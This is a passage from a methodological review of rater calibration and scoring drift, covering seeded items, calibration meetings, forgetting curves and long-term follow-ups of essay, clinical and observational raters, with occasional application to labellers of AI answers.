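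One remedy is to reweight the results so that each original score counts in proportion to its frequency in the earlier year. Donoghue and colleagues found that this gives the statistics the right expected values, but significance tests may still be wrong. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing the two years within each original score. In the last example, the analyst would compare 90% with 75% among the original passes, and 40% with 25% among the original fails. Both comparisons show the stricter standard, and the analyst can combine them into one overall test.

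Donoghue and Sgammato simulated this approach with samples of 50 to 1,000 papers. When there was no drift, the combined tests raised false alarms in about 2% of cases or fewer on average, however the programme had chosen the papers. The ordinary test raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of papers at each score, and worked properly only when the sample matched the original score distribution. This matters in practice because NAEP chooses roughly half its papers in each of these two ways. The combined tests detected large shifts almost every time, but with only 50 papers they often missed smaller ones.

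The separate comparisons need a baseline from double scoring in the original year. A programme that kept only one score per paper cannot reconstruct the 90% and 40% later. Donoghue and colleagues add that the sampling problem affects any check in which one group scores a set of items and another group, or a scoring engine, reviews a selection. A labelling team that chose old comparisons by their original labels and had new raters rejudge them would have the same problem.

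### Linking two years through stable raters

When no common papers link two administrations of a test, analysts can use raters who worked on both and kept the same severity to place the new raters on the old scale. O'Neill (1999), in *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time*, explains how to choose these linking raters. The analyst plots each rater's severity across past administrations, with a margin of two standard errors on either side, and selects those whose values have stayed level. A rater whose severity is consistent within each administration but changes between them can still score papers, though for linking the analyst treats that person as a new rater each time.

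Before relying on the linking raters, the analyst checks whether their severities have changed relative to each other. A change in just one rater is usually easy to see. O'Neill describes a harder case with four linking raters, A, B, C and D. On the second administration, A and C appear more lenient relative to B and D than before. Either A and C have become more lenient, or B and D more severe. The new scores fit both explanations, but each would put the new raters at a different place on the scale. O'Neill suggests trusting the raters with the steadier history, and using enough linking raters that a few who change will stand out.

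Another weakness of his check is that it depends on the raters' relative positions. If all four raters became more lenient by the same amount, those positions would stay the same, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that nobody had changed. Rescoring some old papers or adding seeded items would guard against this.

### Why agreement statistics miss shared drift

Raters who become stricter together can still agree with each other, like the two in the earlier example who both scored the same four essays too low.

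Choosing the second rater at random does not help detect drift shared by the whole pool. As McClellan and colleagues explain, the first and second raters come from the same pool, so neither should score systematically higher. This is true whether the pool is strict or lenient.

Some evidence supports using agreement between raters as a substitute for accuracy. Wind compared 20 raters' scores on 365 student essays with scores from an expert committee. Agreement and model-fit statistics provided information about the raters comparable to that from direct measures of accuracy. This is useful because many programmes cannot afford expert scores for everything. But Wind compared raters within one set of scores and did not follow a team as its standard changed. A rater who often disagrees with colleagues is probably inaccurate while most of the team keeps to the agreed standard, but once most of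 the team has drifted, that rater may be the only one still applying the rubric correctly.

### How many seeded items it takes

Seeded items can reveal both individual and shared drift, but a small set gives a very rough estimate for one rater. If a rater's long-run accuracy is p and the rater judges n seeded items, the standard error of the observed accuracy is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

On a 20-item test, the measured accuracy of a rater who is 90% accurate has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. A fall to 80% accuracy lowers the average score from 18 correct answers to 16, which is hard to distinguish from chance. A rater who is still 90% accurate will get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, and one who has fallen to 80% will get 18 or more right about 21% of the time.

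Suppose a supervisor investigates anyone with 15 or fewer correct answers out of 20. That rule would flag about 4% of raters whose accuracy is still 90%, but it would catch only 37% of those who have fallen to 80%. With 100 items, the standard error drops to 3 points. A rule that flags anyone with 84 or fewer correct would have almost the same false-alarm rate and catch about 87% of those who have fallen to 80%.

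A team that uses 20 seeded items a week can reach 100 by combining five weeks, but older results then dilute newer ones. If a rater is 90% accurate for two weeks and 80% accurate for the next three, the combined figure is about 84%, and the supervisor cannot tell when the change happened without the weekly results.

The team's average is much more precise than one rater's result. If 40 raters each judge 20 seeded items, the team has 800 results, and the standard error is about 1.1 points when errors are independent. A shared fall from 90% to 87% would be almost three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The same fall in one rater's weekly result would be less than half a standard error. A short weekly set can therefore detect drift across the whole team well before it can detect drift in any particular rater.

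These figures apply if the supervisor knows the 90% baseline from a long record. Comparing one week with another is less precise, because both results contain chance error. For accuracy near 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 percentage points for one rater and 1.5 for the team.

The team's standard error of 1.1 points assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all 40 raters receive the same 20 items, though, one confusing item can mislead many of them at once. If any two raters' errors on the same item have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises to about 3.1 points, and a three-point fall is no longer convincing. Giving raters different items from a larger pool avoids most of this increase.

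## Do calibration meetings make raters more accurate or only more alike?

In a calibration meeting, raters usually study anchor examples, score a few items alone, learn the agreed scores and then discuss their mistakes. If their work improves afterwards, any of these steps could be the reason, and some are much harder to organise than others. A group discussion needs every rater at the same time, while hundreds of people can read the same written explanation of an anchor example whenever it suits them.

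Agreement is a poor test of whether the meeting worked, because discussion can raise it without improving accuracy. Imagine five raters who each choose the better of two AI answers, then talk and adopt the majority's choice. On some pairs, each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the agreed winner. On others the losing answer is more tempting, and the chance is only 40%. If the raters make their first choices independently, the discussion has these effects:

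| | Choosing alone | After adopting the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the easier pairs | 60% | 68% |
| Accuracy on the tempting pairs | 40% | 32% |
| Agreement between two raters, on either kind of pair | 52% | 100% |

Raters end up unanimous whether they discuss a pair or a trainer reveals the agreed winner. Discussion makes them more accurate only on pairs that most of them would tend to get right alone. A trainer can also correct them on pairs that most would tend to get wrong, as long as the agreed answer is right.

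### Learning from examples

Experienced people can score consistently with only anchor examples to guide them. In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis asked 20 experienced English teachers to score recorded answers from the TOEFL, an English-language test. In the first session they could listen to some previously scored answers, but had no rubric and no training. Their severity and internal consistency were already typical of raters on working language tests.

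The teachers then studied the rubric, heard more examples with explanations of the scores, and practised with the correct score shown after each attempt. Afterwards they agreed more often with each other and with the reference scores. Over three further sessions their accuracy rose somewhat further, but little else changed. All 20 teachers took the training, so the study had no untrained group for measuring how much of the gain came from practice.

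The better raters replayed the examples more often and took longer to decide. Consulting examples may improve scoring, or careful raters may both consult examples more and score better. Davis recommends keeping the examples available during scoring, which takes little effort even if consulting them doesn't improve scoring.

Davis also suspected that raters judge a response partly by comparing it with others they have heard, and found a small correlation between each score and the one before it. But raters were worse at telling responses apart when they heard two and decided whether both deserved the same score than when they scored each one separately. Many said they struggled to remember the first recording while judging the second.

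Older experiments on ratings of job and teaching performance show that the content of training matters. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* (Raczynski, 2014) reviews two kinds. Frame-of-reference training teaches raters the standard through examples of weak, average and strong performance. Rater error training warns them against suspicious patterns, such as too many high scores or the same score on every criterion (a halo effect).

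Pulakos (1984) randomly assigned 108 students to frame-of-reference training, error training, both or neither, then had them rate five recordings of managers talking to employees. Students given only frame-of-reference training came closest to the experts' ratings, and those given only error training were the least accurate. In an earlier experiment with 72 students, Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that error training reduced leniency and halo effects but left raters less accurate than people with no training. Learning what good ratings were supposed to look like had not helped them recognise a good performance. Telling labellers to disagree less could similarly reduce disagreement while making their labels less accurate.

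Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) combined 29 studies, mostly of job-performance ratings, and found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. This is good evidence for teaching raters a standard through examples, but it does not show that they need to learn it as a group.

### Does group discussion add anything?

Raczynski tested this directly in a writing assessment for tenth-grade students in Georgia, randomly assigning 66 raters to six groups of 11. All the raters had worked on at least one earlier scoring project. Three groups trained collaboratively and three at their own pace.

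All raters used the same materials. They scored each essay separately for ideas, organization, style and conventions (grammar and mechanics). For each of these traits, they studied 18 anchor essays with short notes explaining the scores, then scored ten practice essays and read the notes on those. In the collaborative groups, a trainer led one discussion after the anchor essays and another after the practice essays. Self-paced raters instead had two private conversations with a trainer and no organised discussion with other raters.

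After training, all the raters scored the same 50 essays. Four experts had already scored these independently, and a rater's score counted as accurate only if it matched the experts' agreed score exactly. Four raters dropped out, which left 62. Converted to percentages, the estimates from Raczynski's statistical model give a typical rater these chances of an accurate score:

| | Self-paced | Collaborative |
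|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 71% | 71% |
| Organization | 76% | 76% |
| Style | 73% | 74% |
| Conventions | 71% | 75% |

Only the difference for conventions was statistically significant, and it disappeared in a better-fitting model that accounted for how hard the essays were to score. Most self-paced raters finished training in six hours, while the collaborative groups took nine.

Raczynski concludes that the two methods were equivalent, which slightly overstates the evidence. By the study's own calculation, a trial of this size had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small difference, and less if raters in the same group tended to resemble each other. For ideas, the margin of error is about four percentage points in either direction. A large benefit from group discussion therefore looks unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

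Raczynski had expected discussion to help most with difficult essays. When scoring ideas, self-paced raters were accurate 79% of the time if all four experts had given the same score and 63% if one had dissented. The collaborative raters' accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 78% to 64%. For organization, the collaborative raters' accuracy fell from 83% to 66%, compared with a fall from 80% to 69% for the self-paced raters. Organization was the only one of the four scores for which the two groups' falls differed significantly, and the difference was barely significant, so it may be due to chance. The result does not support the idea that difficult essays need group discussion.

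The self-paced raters still had written explanations and a trainer to question, so Raczynski did not test replacing meetings with scored essays alone. Because the experts had excluded any essay on which they split evenly, the trial also cannot show which method works better on the most disputed essays.

Earlier studies of writing assessment also show no clear advantage for meetings. In Wolfe and McVay (2010), raters who trained online at their own pace were more accurate on 400 expert-scored responses than raters who trained together. Knoch, Read and von Randow (2007) compared eight raters who trained online at their own pace with eight who trained face to face. The online training did more to reduce severity and leniency, while the face-to-face training did more to reduce halo effects. The study did not compare the raters' scores with experts' scores, so it cannot show which group became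 more accurate. Neither study assigned raters at random.

Meetings do not always make raters alike, either. Weigle (1998) had 16 raters score essays before and after training that included group discussion. Afterwards each rater scored more consistently, but some were still harsher than others.

### Why a better test result may not mean better scores

Training can improve raters' results on a calibration test more than it improves their live scoring. Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, followed new essay raters as they gained experience. They estimated that an additional training session raised accuracy on calibration essays by about six percent on average, with a smaller effect on monitoring essays, which programmes use to check raters during live scoring.

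Choi and Wolfe's follow-up analysis supports the explanation that the calibration test screens out weak raters, over the possibility that raters learned to pass the test without learning to score. Raters who do badly on the test don't get to score, so their weak work never appears in the monitoring results.

In a simplified example, a rater matches the agreed score on 85% of essays on good days and 55% on bad days. The calibration test identifies the bad days without error and keeps the rater from scoring on them. The share of bad days falls from 50% to 30% after the extra training.

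| | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on calibration essays | 70% | 76% |
| Days on which the rater may score | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy on monitoring essays | 85% | 85% |

The training works by letting the rater pass the calibration test, and so score, on more days. Students' scores are no more accurate than before, because the test already stopped the rater from scoring on bad days. Real calibration tests are short, and raters sometimes pass them on bad days, so monitoring should also show some improvement, as it did in Choi and Wolfe's data.

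In this example, the same training would raise the accuracy of a team's labels from 70% to 76% if the team tested its raters but let them all work regardless of the result. The value of a training session therefore depends on what the team does with raters who fail the test.

Choi and Wolfe also found that raters became more accurate with experience on average, though the pattern varied between raters. A supervisor who compares new raters' accuracy before and after a meeting may therefore credit the meeting with improvement that would have come from practice. This problem is probably greatest with new staff, since Davis's experienced teachers gained much less from further scoring.

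### Mixed results from clinical exams

Medical schools often test practical skills by having examiners watch students examine or talk to a patient. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of how schools prepare these examiners. Most of the calibration studies used recorded performances, agreed scores and group discussion. Some found modest improvements in accuracy or agreement, others found little change, and in several the examiners became stricter.

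In a study by Weitz and colleagues (2014), one group of physicians attended a 90-minute workshop where they scored four recorded performances and discussed them, while another group had no training. Both groups then scored recordings of students. The trained physicians gave lower scores, but their scores were no closer to an expert panel's. The workshop may have replaced some errors of leniency with errors of severity.

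Pell and colleagues (2008) also found that trained examiners gave lower marks than untrained ones. The researchers did not compare either group's marks with an agreed standard, so the lower marks could have been more or less accurate.

The results for physical therapists were more encouraging. Watari and colleagues (2023) had 36 of them score three recordings. One group then rewatched the recordings and discussed them in two 90-minute online sessions, while the other received only an explanation of the rubric. The discussion group scored new recordings more accurately, although therapists who had been accurate from the start did not benefit. Because the discussion group also spent more time with the examples, the study cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of extra practice.

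Thampy and colleagues consider a 2026 trial by Yeates and colleagues the strongest of the 20 studies. Yeates and colleagues randomly assigned 171 examiners at 12 medical schools to calibration or no calibration. The calibrated examiners spent 35 minutes watching one excellent and one borderline performance, reading explanations of the agreed scores and discussing them. Both groups then scored two new performances, one borderline and one good.

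Calibration did not improve overall accuracy, the trial's main measure. It did improve accuracy on the borderline performance and brought examiners who gave unusually high or low scores closer to the rest, but these were secondary results and so are less certain. The examiners had also just watched a borderline performance of the same task, so they may have learned to recognise that level without improving more generally. Even this would be useful in a pass-or-fail exam, where errors near the borderline matter most.

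Thampy and colleagues suggest that discussion with a facilitator was critical to the programmes that worked. They argue that examples are unlikely to align examiners' judgements unless the examiners also explain and negotiate their reasoning. This seems to conflict with Raczynski's result, but the two are compatible if discussion helps by giving raters the reasons for a score. Raczynski's self-paced raters could read those reasons and question a trainer about them.

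The 20 studies cannot settle the question, because almost all used the same general method and few described its parts in enough detail to compare them. Thampy and colleagues also did not formally grade the studies' quality, so some of the disappointing results may be due to weak research rather than ineffective training. They warn that, without better evidence, calibration could become a ritual that schools perform because others expect it.

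### Announced checks and shared habits

Raters may also behave differently in a meeting than in their everyday work, because in the meeting they know someone is checking. Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, compared the accuracy of observers trained to code behaviour when they knew about a check and when they believed nobody could check them. Every observer was markedly less accurate when they believed they could not be checked. On the first day of secret checking, their average match with the agreed codings was 25 percentage points lower than at the end of training.

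Reid's observers were inexperienced, with a median of six hours' training, and had to use 33 categories. Romanczyk and colleagues (1973), in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, found an even larger fall among observers who had at least three months' training and experience and used only nine categories, so inexperience and the number of categories do not seem to explain the fall. The accuracy of Taplin and Reid's students also fell as soon as they thought real data collection had begun.

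The timing suggests that these observers took less care when they thought nobody would know, rather than gradually forgetting the standard. Another calibration meeting might confirm that they knew the rules without changing how they worked the next day. Unmarked seeded items are better suited to this problem.

Romanczyk and colleagues also considered whether observers adapt to the particular person checking them. Two assessors worked at the same time, each using a different version of the same code. During the announced checks, observers knew that one assessor was measuring their reliability but not that the other was. If observers adapt to the person they know is checking, they should match that assessor's version more closely. The researchers called measuring reliability "a reactive process", meaning that the check changes what it measures. Raters in a calibration meeting could likewise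 learn their trainer's preferences, and they would then look accurate for as long as that trainer supplied the answers.

Agreement can also mislead because people who work together may develop shared habits. Kent and colleagues (1977), in *Observer reliability as a function of circumstances of assessment*, varied whether observers knew about a check and whether a supervisor was present, and compared observers with either their usual partners or people from other pairs. A summary of the study for behaviour analysts recommends keeping observers unaware of checks, monitoring their sessions and measuring agreement between independent pairs.

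Comparing people from different pairs or teams can reveal shared drift that a comparison within one team would miss. If labellers on the same team agree on 90% of items, but labellers on different teams agree on only 75%, the teams have probably developed different standards. The comparison will miss drift if both teams have moved in the same direction, perhaps because they attend the same calibration meeting.

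The evidence that observers become careless without checks is stronger than the evidence that meetings cause shared drift. The closest evidence for shared drift is Weitz's study of physicians, in which the workshop group was stricter than the untrained group but no more accurate. But the study compared the groups after only one workshop, so it does not show that a team's standard moves further with each meeting.

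Observer teams can also recode old material, much as essay programmes rescore old papers. Ellgring's *Comment* discusses a procedure that requires more than 90% agreement between observers and more than 80% consistency within each observer's codings over time. Ellgring considers these checks reasonable and necessary but not sufficient. If every observer misunderstood a category from the start and kept making the same mistake, the team would pass both checks.

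### Should raters share scores or reasons?

Researchers also disagree about what calibration should achieve. Thampy and colleagues distinguish between getting examiners to give the same scores and getting them to reason about performance in a shared way. On the first view, differences between examiners are errors that training should reduce. On the second, some differences reflect legitimate professional judgement, and examiners need to be able to explain and defend their decisions.

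Fairness is a strong reason to want examiners' scores to match. If two examiners would give the same performance different results, whether a student passes may depend on which examiner they get. That is unfair to a student who fails, even if both examiners have thoughtful reasons for their scores.

But pressure to agree can hide useful disagreement. If a student explains a treatment accurately but too briefly, one experienced examiner might give more weight to the accuracy and another to whether the patient understood. Thampy and colleagues point out that conversations allow several defensible approaches, while physical examinations usually have clearer rules. They cite a study by Koo and colleagues in which training improved examiners' accuracy on a physical examination but not on communication tasks. Preference labels raise the same difficulty when people have good reasons to want different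 answers.

Accuracy and agreement overlap in practice. Two raters may both give an essay a 3, one because its evidence is weak and the other because it is badly organised. They will probably disagree if the next essay has strong evidence but poor organisation. Asking raters for their reasons can reveal this difference before it affects live scores.

Supporters of calibration meetings can answer the worry about conformity with fixed anchor examples and private first scores. If raters record their scores before anyone speaks, the majority cannot influence those scores, and the supervisor has a record of how accurate each rater was alone. The anchor examples have scores agreed outside the group, which give the trainer a reason to correct the majority when it is wrong. In the tempting-pairs example, the private choices would still show 40% accuracy after discussion made everyone unanimous.

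Interviews with clinical examiners offer some support for this order. Edwards and colleagues (2025), whose study Thampy and colleagues include in their review, gave 16 examiners a panel's agreed score and its justification either before or after they watched a recorded performance. Examiners engaged less with the recording when they already knew the score. When they scored first and then learned that the panel disagreed, some reconsidered their standard, while others dismissed the panel's score, particularly if they found its explanation unconvincing. Edwards and colleagues did not measure whether either order made later scores more accurate.

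These safeguards depend on the quality of the anchor examples. Raczynski's experts kept only essays on which at least three of the four agreed, and all four agreed on most of those they used for training. This makes the agreed scores more trustworthy but gives raters less practice with the essays they are most likely to get wrong. Raczynski therefore proposes testing whether more ambiguous examples would prepare raters better.

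Fixed examples don't prevent later drift either. The examiners in *Good role models?* calibrated on videos that other trained examiners had coded for earlier studies, so they could not invent their own standard. One examiner in the study still drifted, and a colleague had to recode the brushing movements in every video.

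## How long does calibration last?

How long a rater stays accurate after calibration depends partly on whether the rater keeps using the rubric. "Three days after calibration" can mean three days of scoring or three days away from it, and researchers have studied both. Their studies cover intervals from a few days to three years, but the raters, tasks and measures differ too much for the results to form a single curve of accuracy over time.

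### Three days of scoring

Wendler and colleagues studied 46 experienced GRE raters, each of whom scored up to 630 essays. They asked whether calibration affects accuracy and whether raters could calibrate less often. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three scoring days. They concluded that GRE raters may not need to calibrate every day, and that calibrating less often is unlikely to reduce accuracy.

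Calibration lasted at least three days, but the result doesn't show whether it wears off soon after that or lasts a month. The raters were also experienced, and new raters may depend more on what they learned in their latest session.

Wendler and colleagues caution that the mix of scores among the study's essays did not necessarily match what raters see in ordinary work. A different mix can hide a decline in accuracy. Suppose raters become 10 percentage points less accurate on essays that deserve a 3 or a 4 and stay equally accurate on all the others. If 3s and 4s make up a third of the essays in a study, overall accuracy falls by about 3 points. If they make up three-quarters of the essays in live scoring, it falls by 7.5 points. The study would instead exaggerate the decline if accuracy fell only on scores that are rarer in live scoring than in the study.

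Accuracy may also depend on the type of essay question. The study used two types, but each rater scored only one, so any difference in accuracy between the types could be partly due to differences between the two groups of raters.

### Days away from scoring

In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found that GRE raters in live scoring were less accurate when more days had passed since their last session. Their model also included the time a rater spent on each response and the number of consecutive days the rater had been scoring.

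A later analysis of GRE and TOEFL essays found the same pattern in the calibration sets that raters complete before a session and in live scoring, which it measured with seeded items. The live scoring result is more worrying because it suggests that a calibration set can reveal that a rater is out of practice without fully restoring their accuracy. If it fully restored accuracy, the length of the gap should no longer matter once live scoring began.

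However, these gaps were not assigned at random. Raters who take long breaks may have less experience, or may be fitting the work around another job. Models of this kind can remove stable differences between raters by giving each one a separate baseline, but they can't account for everything else that changes around a break. For example, a rater who returns after a month because the programme is short of staff may also face a heavier workload that week.

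Setting a limit on gaps requires knowing how fast accuracy falls as they lengthen. The models use the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the correct score. The table shows two hypothetical rates of decline for a rater who starts at 80% accuracy.

| Fall in log-odds per day away | After 3 days | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.5% | 78.4% | 74.8% |
| 0.05 | 77.5% | 70.8% | 47.2% |

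Both rows show a negative effect of the scoring gap, and with enough data both effects would be statistically significant. A week's holiday would do little harm to a rater's accuracy in the first row but would lower it by about six points in the second.

The results on breaks are compatible with those of Wendler and colleagues if scoring itself keeps raters calibrated. Their raters went three days without needing another calibration, but they applied the rubric on each of those days. Their result therefore doesn't show that a rater who calibrates on Friday will be as accurate after a long weekend.

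### A forgetting curve for raters

Psychologists have long modelled how skills grow with practice and fade without it. Walsh, Arslan and Finn (2021), in *Computational Cognitive Modeling of Human Calibration and Validity Response Scoring*, applied one such model, the Predictive Performance Equation, to GRE raters' scoring of calibration sets and seeded items. Kumar, Benjamin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets*, write its central part as:

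M = N^c × T^(−d)

M is the strength of the skill, N is the amount of practice and T is the time that has passed. The learning rate, c, controls how much each extra bit of practice helps, and the decay rate, d, controls how quickly the skill fades.

Kumar and colleagues set c at 0.1. If we take d to be 0.2 for illustration, M falls by 37% between one day and ten days after practice, and by another 37% of what remained by day 100. Most of the forgetting happens early, so extending a break from one day to ten matters as much, in proportion, as extending it from ten days to 100.

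Extra practice is a weak defence against this. With the same values, doubling the amount of practice raises M by only 7%. A rater would need 100 times as much practice to have the same skill after ten days as after one. (M is not accuracy. A further formula converts it into expected performance, so a 37% fall in M does not mean that a rater makes 37% more errors.)

The timing of practice also matters, because it changes the decay rate:

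d = b + m × the average of 1 / ln(lag + e)

Here b and m are constants, e is about 2.718, and each lag is the time between one practice and the next. Longer lags make the fraction smaller, which lowers d and slows forgetting. With time in seconds, the fraction is 0.24 for a lag of one minute, 0.09 for a day and 0.08 for a week. Spreading practice over several days instead of one morning therefore slows forgetting considerably, but spreading it over several weeks adds little more. A rater who scores 20 training essays in one sitting should forget the standard faster than one who scores five a day for four days.

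The equation describes only forgetting, but raters can also lose accuracy by learning something new, such as a colleague's habit of rewarding long essays. More practice of the same kind would strengthen that habit, whereas in the equation, practice always improves accuracy. The equation is therefore a poor guide to changes in severity during months of continuous scoring, when raters get plenty of practice.

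### Losing the standard or just being rusty

Kumar and colleagues also studied what happens when people return after a long break. Their data came from 39,157 people who played one of two online games over a period of up to five years. In one game, players identified which way a bird was facing while ignoring the birds around it. In the other, they switched between two rules depending on the colour of some leaves.

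In their first game after 100 days away, players had lost about 20% of their earlier improvement. After 400 days, they had lost about half. Most of the loss had disappeared by the second game. In the bird game, players lost nearly all their improvement after 800 days, but a single 45-second round brought them back to their previous level.

Kumar and colleagues explain this by separating skill, which builds slowly and lasts, from readiness, which people lose between sessions but quickly regain. Readiness includes paying attention in the right way and remembering the rules and controls.

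Something similar may happen to raters. If a rater who has been away is mainly out of the habit, scoring a few essays with agreed scores might restore their accuracy. If they have forgotten what separates a 3 from a 4, they would need to study the anchor examples again. A programme could investigate this by comparing a returning rater's accuracy on the first few seeded items of the day with their accuracy on later ones. A quick recovery would suggest that the rater was out of the habit, while accuracy that stayed low would suggest that they had forgotten the standard.

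Raters will probably recover more slowly than the players did, because each game had clear right answers and showed players their accuracy at the end of every round. A rater scoring ordinary essays usually doesn't find out which scores were wrong. The players were also unusually committed. Kumar and colleagues included only people with more than 50 sessions, and they couldn't measure forgetting in people who never returned from a break.

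Results from the games also suggest caution about using a forgetting curve far beyond the intervals it was designed for. Players lost as much between days 700 and 800 as in the first 100 days, whereas the Predictive Performance Equation predicts that forgetting slows over time. Kumar and colleagues note that the equation was not built for such long breaks, and they left it out of their main comparison of models.

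### Weeks and months after training

Thampy and colleagues reviewed studies of clinical examiners. Among the studies that trained examiners on the same task they would later score, four measured the effect immediately, with mixed results. They report gains in both studies that measured it after a month, but none in the one study at four days or the one at two months.

Across these studies, calibration had no effect by the fourth day, worked after a month and had failed by the second month. The results probably differ because the studies tested different training on different people, rather than because of how much time had passed. Most of the studies also measured the examiners only once after training, so they cannot show whether an effect faded.

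The four-day result comes from Weitz's study, in which a workshop made physicians stricter but no more accurate. The researchers did not test the physicians immediately afterwards, so the workshop may never have improved their accuracy, rather than producing a gain that faded.

The same problem affects the result at two months. In 1980, Newble and colleagues had 18 examiners score recordings of students examining the nerves of a patient's legs. The researchers then divided the examiners into three groups. One group had no further training, another had a 30-minute session on the marking criteria, and the third had that session plus two hours of analysing and discussing a recording. Two months later, all the examiners scored the original recordings again, and the training had not significantly improved their agreement.

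Thampy and colleagues suggest that an earlier benefit may have worn off, but without a test soon after training, it is equally possible that there was no benefit. If the three groups were equal in size, each had only six examiners, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The reported result also concerns agreement, not accuracy.

One of the two studies listed at one month, Lin and colleagues (2013), did not really test a one-month delay. Nine raters scored recordings of two students performing a dental procedure, attended weekly training for a month, and scored the recordings again at the end of the programme. Thampy and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of the result, reporting a significant rise in agreement in one place and no significant improvement in another.

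Watari's study of 36 physical therapists is the only one of these to test the same people both soon after training and a month later. The discussion group was more accurate than the comparison group both times. This suggests that some benefit can last a month, at least for the one physical examination the therapists had trained on.

Even so, trained raters can become less accurate while staying ahead of a comparison group. Suppose trained raters fall from 85% to 78% accuracy over a month while untrained raters fall from 70% to 68%. The trained group still leads by 10 points, down from 15, but a programme that needs 80% accuracy would have to calibrate them again.

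In their review, Thampy and colleagues found no study of refresher training, although many institutions require their examiners to take it. They also classed none of the 20 studies as measuring sustained results in later live exams, the highest level in their scheme for judging evaluations.

### Five months between two rounds

*Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer interval. Hemifacial spasm causes involuntary contractions on one side of the face. Six clinicians rated recordings of 45 patients on five scales, attended a training session and then rated the same recordings again. In the session they scored five other patients independently, discussed their differences and agreed on how to rate each one.

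Lee and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls when differences between raters are large compared with differences between patients. The average rose on every scale:

| Scale | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Jankovic | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Hemifacial Spasm Grading Scale | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Lee | 0.47 | 0.59 |
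| Chen | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Tunc | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The researchers treated none of these gains as significant, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two rounds overlapped on every scale. But two such intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is significant, so the clinicians may have improved more than the researchers concluded.

But the training may not have caused the improvement. Before the second round, the team also simplified the wording of the scales and removed ambiguous phrases. Agreement rose least on the Tunc scale, the only one without ambiguous wording to fix. That scale also had the least room to improve, so the comparison is inconclusive, but clearer rubrics may explain much of the gain on the other four.

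The two rounds of rating were 138 to 184 days apart, with the training between them, so its effects had less time than that to fade before the second round. Lee and colleagues found that, on every scale, clinicians who waited longer between training and the second round tended to return to the way they had rated before training. The trend was not statistically significant, and the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. They recommend that future studies examine the delay systematically.

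Some habits lasted through both rounds. Clinicians who gave higher severity ratings than their colleagues before training still tended to do so afterwards, although the differences were smaller.

### One and three years

The longest follow-up comes from children's mental health services in Ontario, Canada. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012) studied practitioners who use the Child and Adolescent Functional Assessment Scale. The scale covers eight areas of a child's life, such as school, home and mood. Practitioners score each area 0, 10, 20 or 30, with higher scores for more serious problems.

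The main group was 315 practitioners who had attended a two-day workshop and passed a test on ten written case descriptions. Barwick and colleagues compared the practitioners' scores with the agreed scores at the start, after one year and after three years. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores, plotted against each other, form a rising straight line.

| Area | Start | 1 year | 3 years |
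|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.956 | 0.971 | 0.982 |
| Home | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.973 |
| Community | 0.973 | 0.958 | 0.986 |
| Behaviour towards others | 0.953 | 0.885 | 0.945 |
| Mood | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0.916 |
| Self-harm | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.977 |
| Substance use | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Thinking | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| Total score | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.986 |

Some correlations fell slightly, others rose, and the total score barely changed. These figures suggest that calibration lasts for years, but there are several reasons to think they overstate how long it lasts.

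Ontario required certified raters to complete booster exercises every year, and the study's one-year check was itself a set of ten booster cases. Practitioners tested at three years had therefore completed a refresher within the previous two years, or more recently if they had followed the annual rule. Scores for behaviour may have fallen and then recovered because practitioners forgot part of the standard and the booster restored it, or because the cases in the first booster were harder.

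All 315 practitioners completed the one-year check, but 122 were also missing at three years. If the 193 who remained had an accuracy of 90% and the missing ones would have managed only 70%, the average for all 315 would be 82%. In a separate analysis, practitioners who stayed had almost the same starting correlations as the full group, so they do not seem to have been better raters at the outset. They may, however, have kept up the work more than those who left.

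The group may have been unusually diligent even before anyone dropped out. Only 61% of other certified practitioners in the same organisations completed the one-year booster.

The choice of statistic is a more basic problem, because a correlation does not change when a rater shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose ten cases have agreed scores of 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20. Three years later, a practitioner scores every case 10 points too high. The correlation with the agreed scores is still exactly 1, but the practitioner has not given a single correct score. If the same shift affected all eight areas, each child's total would be 80 points too high on a scale that ends at 240. (With some agreed scores of 30, the practitioner could not go any higher on those cases, and the correlation would fall a little.)

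This measure cannot detect uniform severity or leniency, which is one of the most common things programmes check for when they monitor raters. Ontario's certification rule would have detected it, because the rule counts errors and allows at most two in ten. Tracking the number of exact matches over three years would have shown much better how long calibration lasts.

Averages can also hide individual drift. For mood, the standard deviation of practitioners' correlations rose from 0.05 after one year to 0.15 after three, so some practitioners must have fallen well below the average of 0.916.

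The test cases were also easier than the practitioners' real work. Barwick and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reliability was 0.90 for written case descriptions but 0.66 for actual case data. A practitioner who can still score a tidy training case after three years may struggle with an incomplete file.

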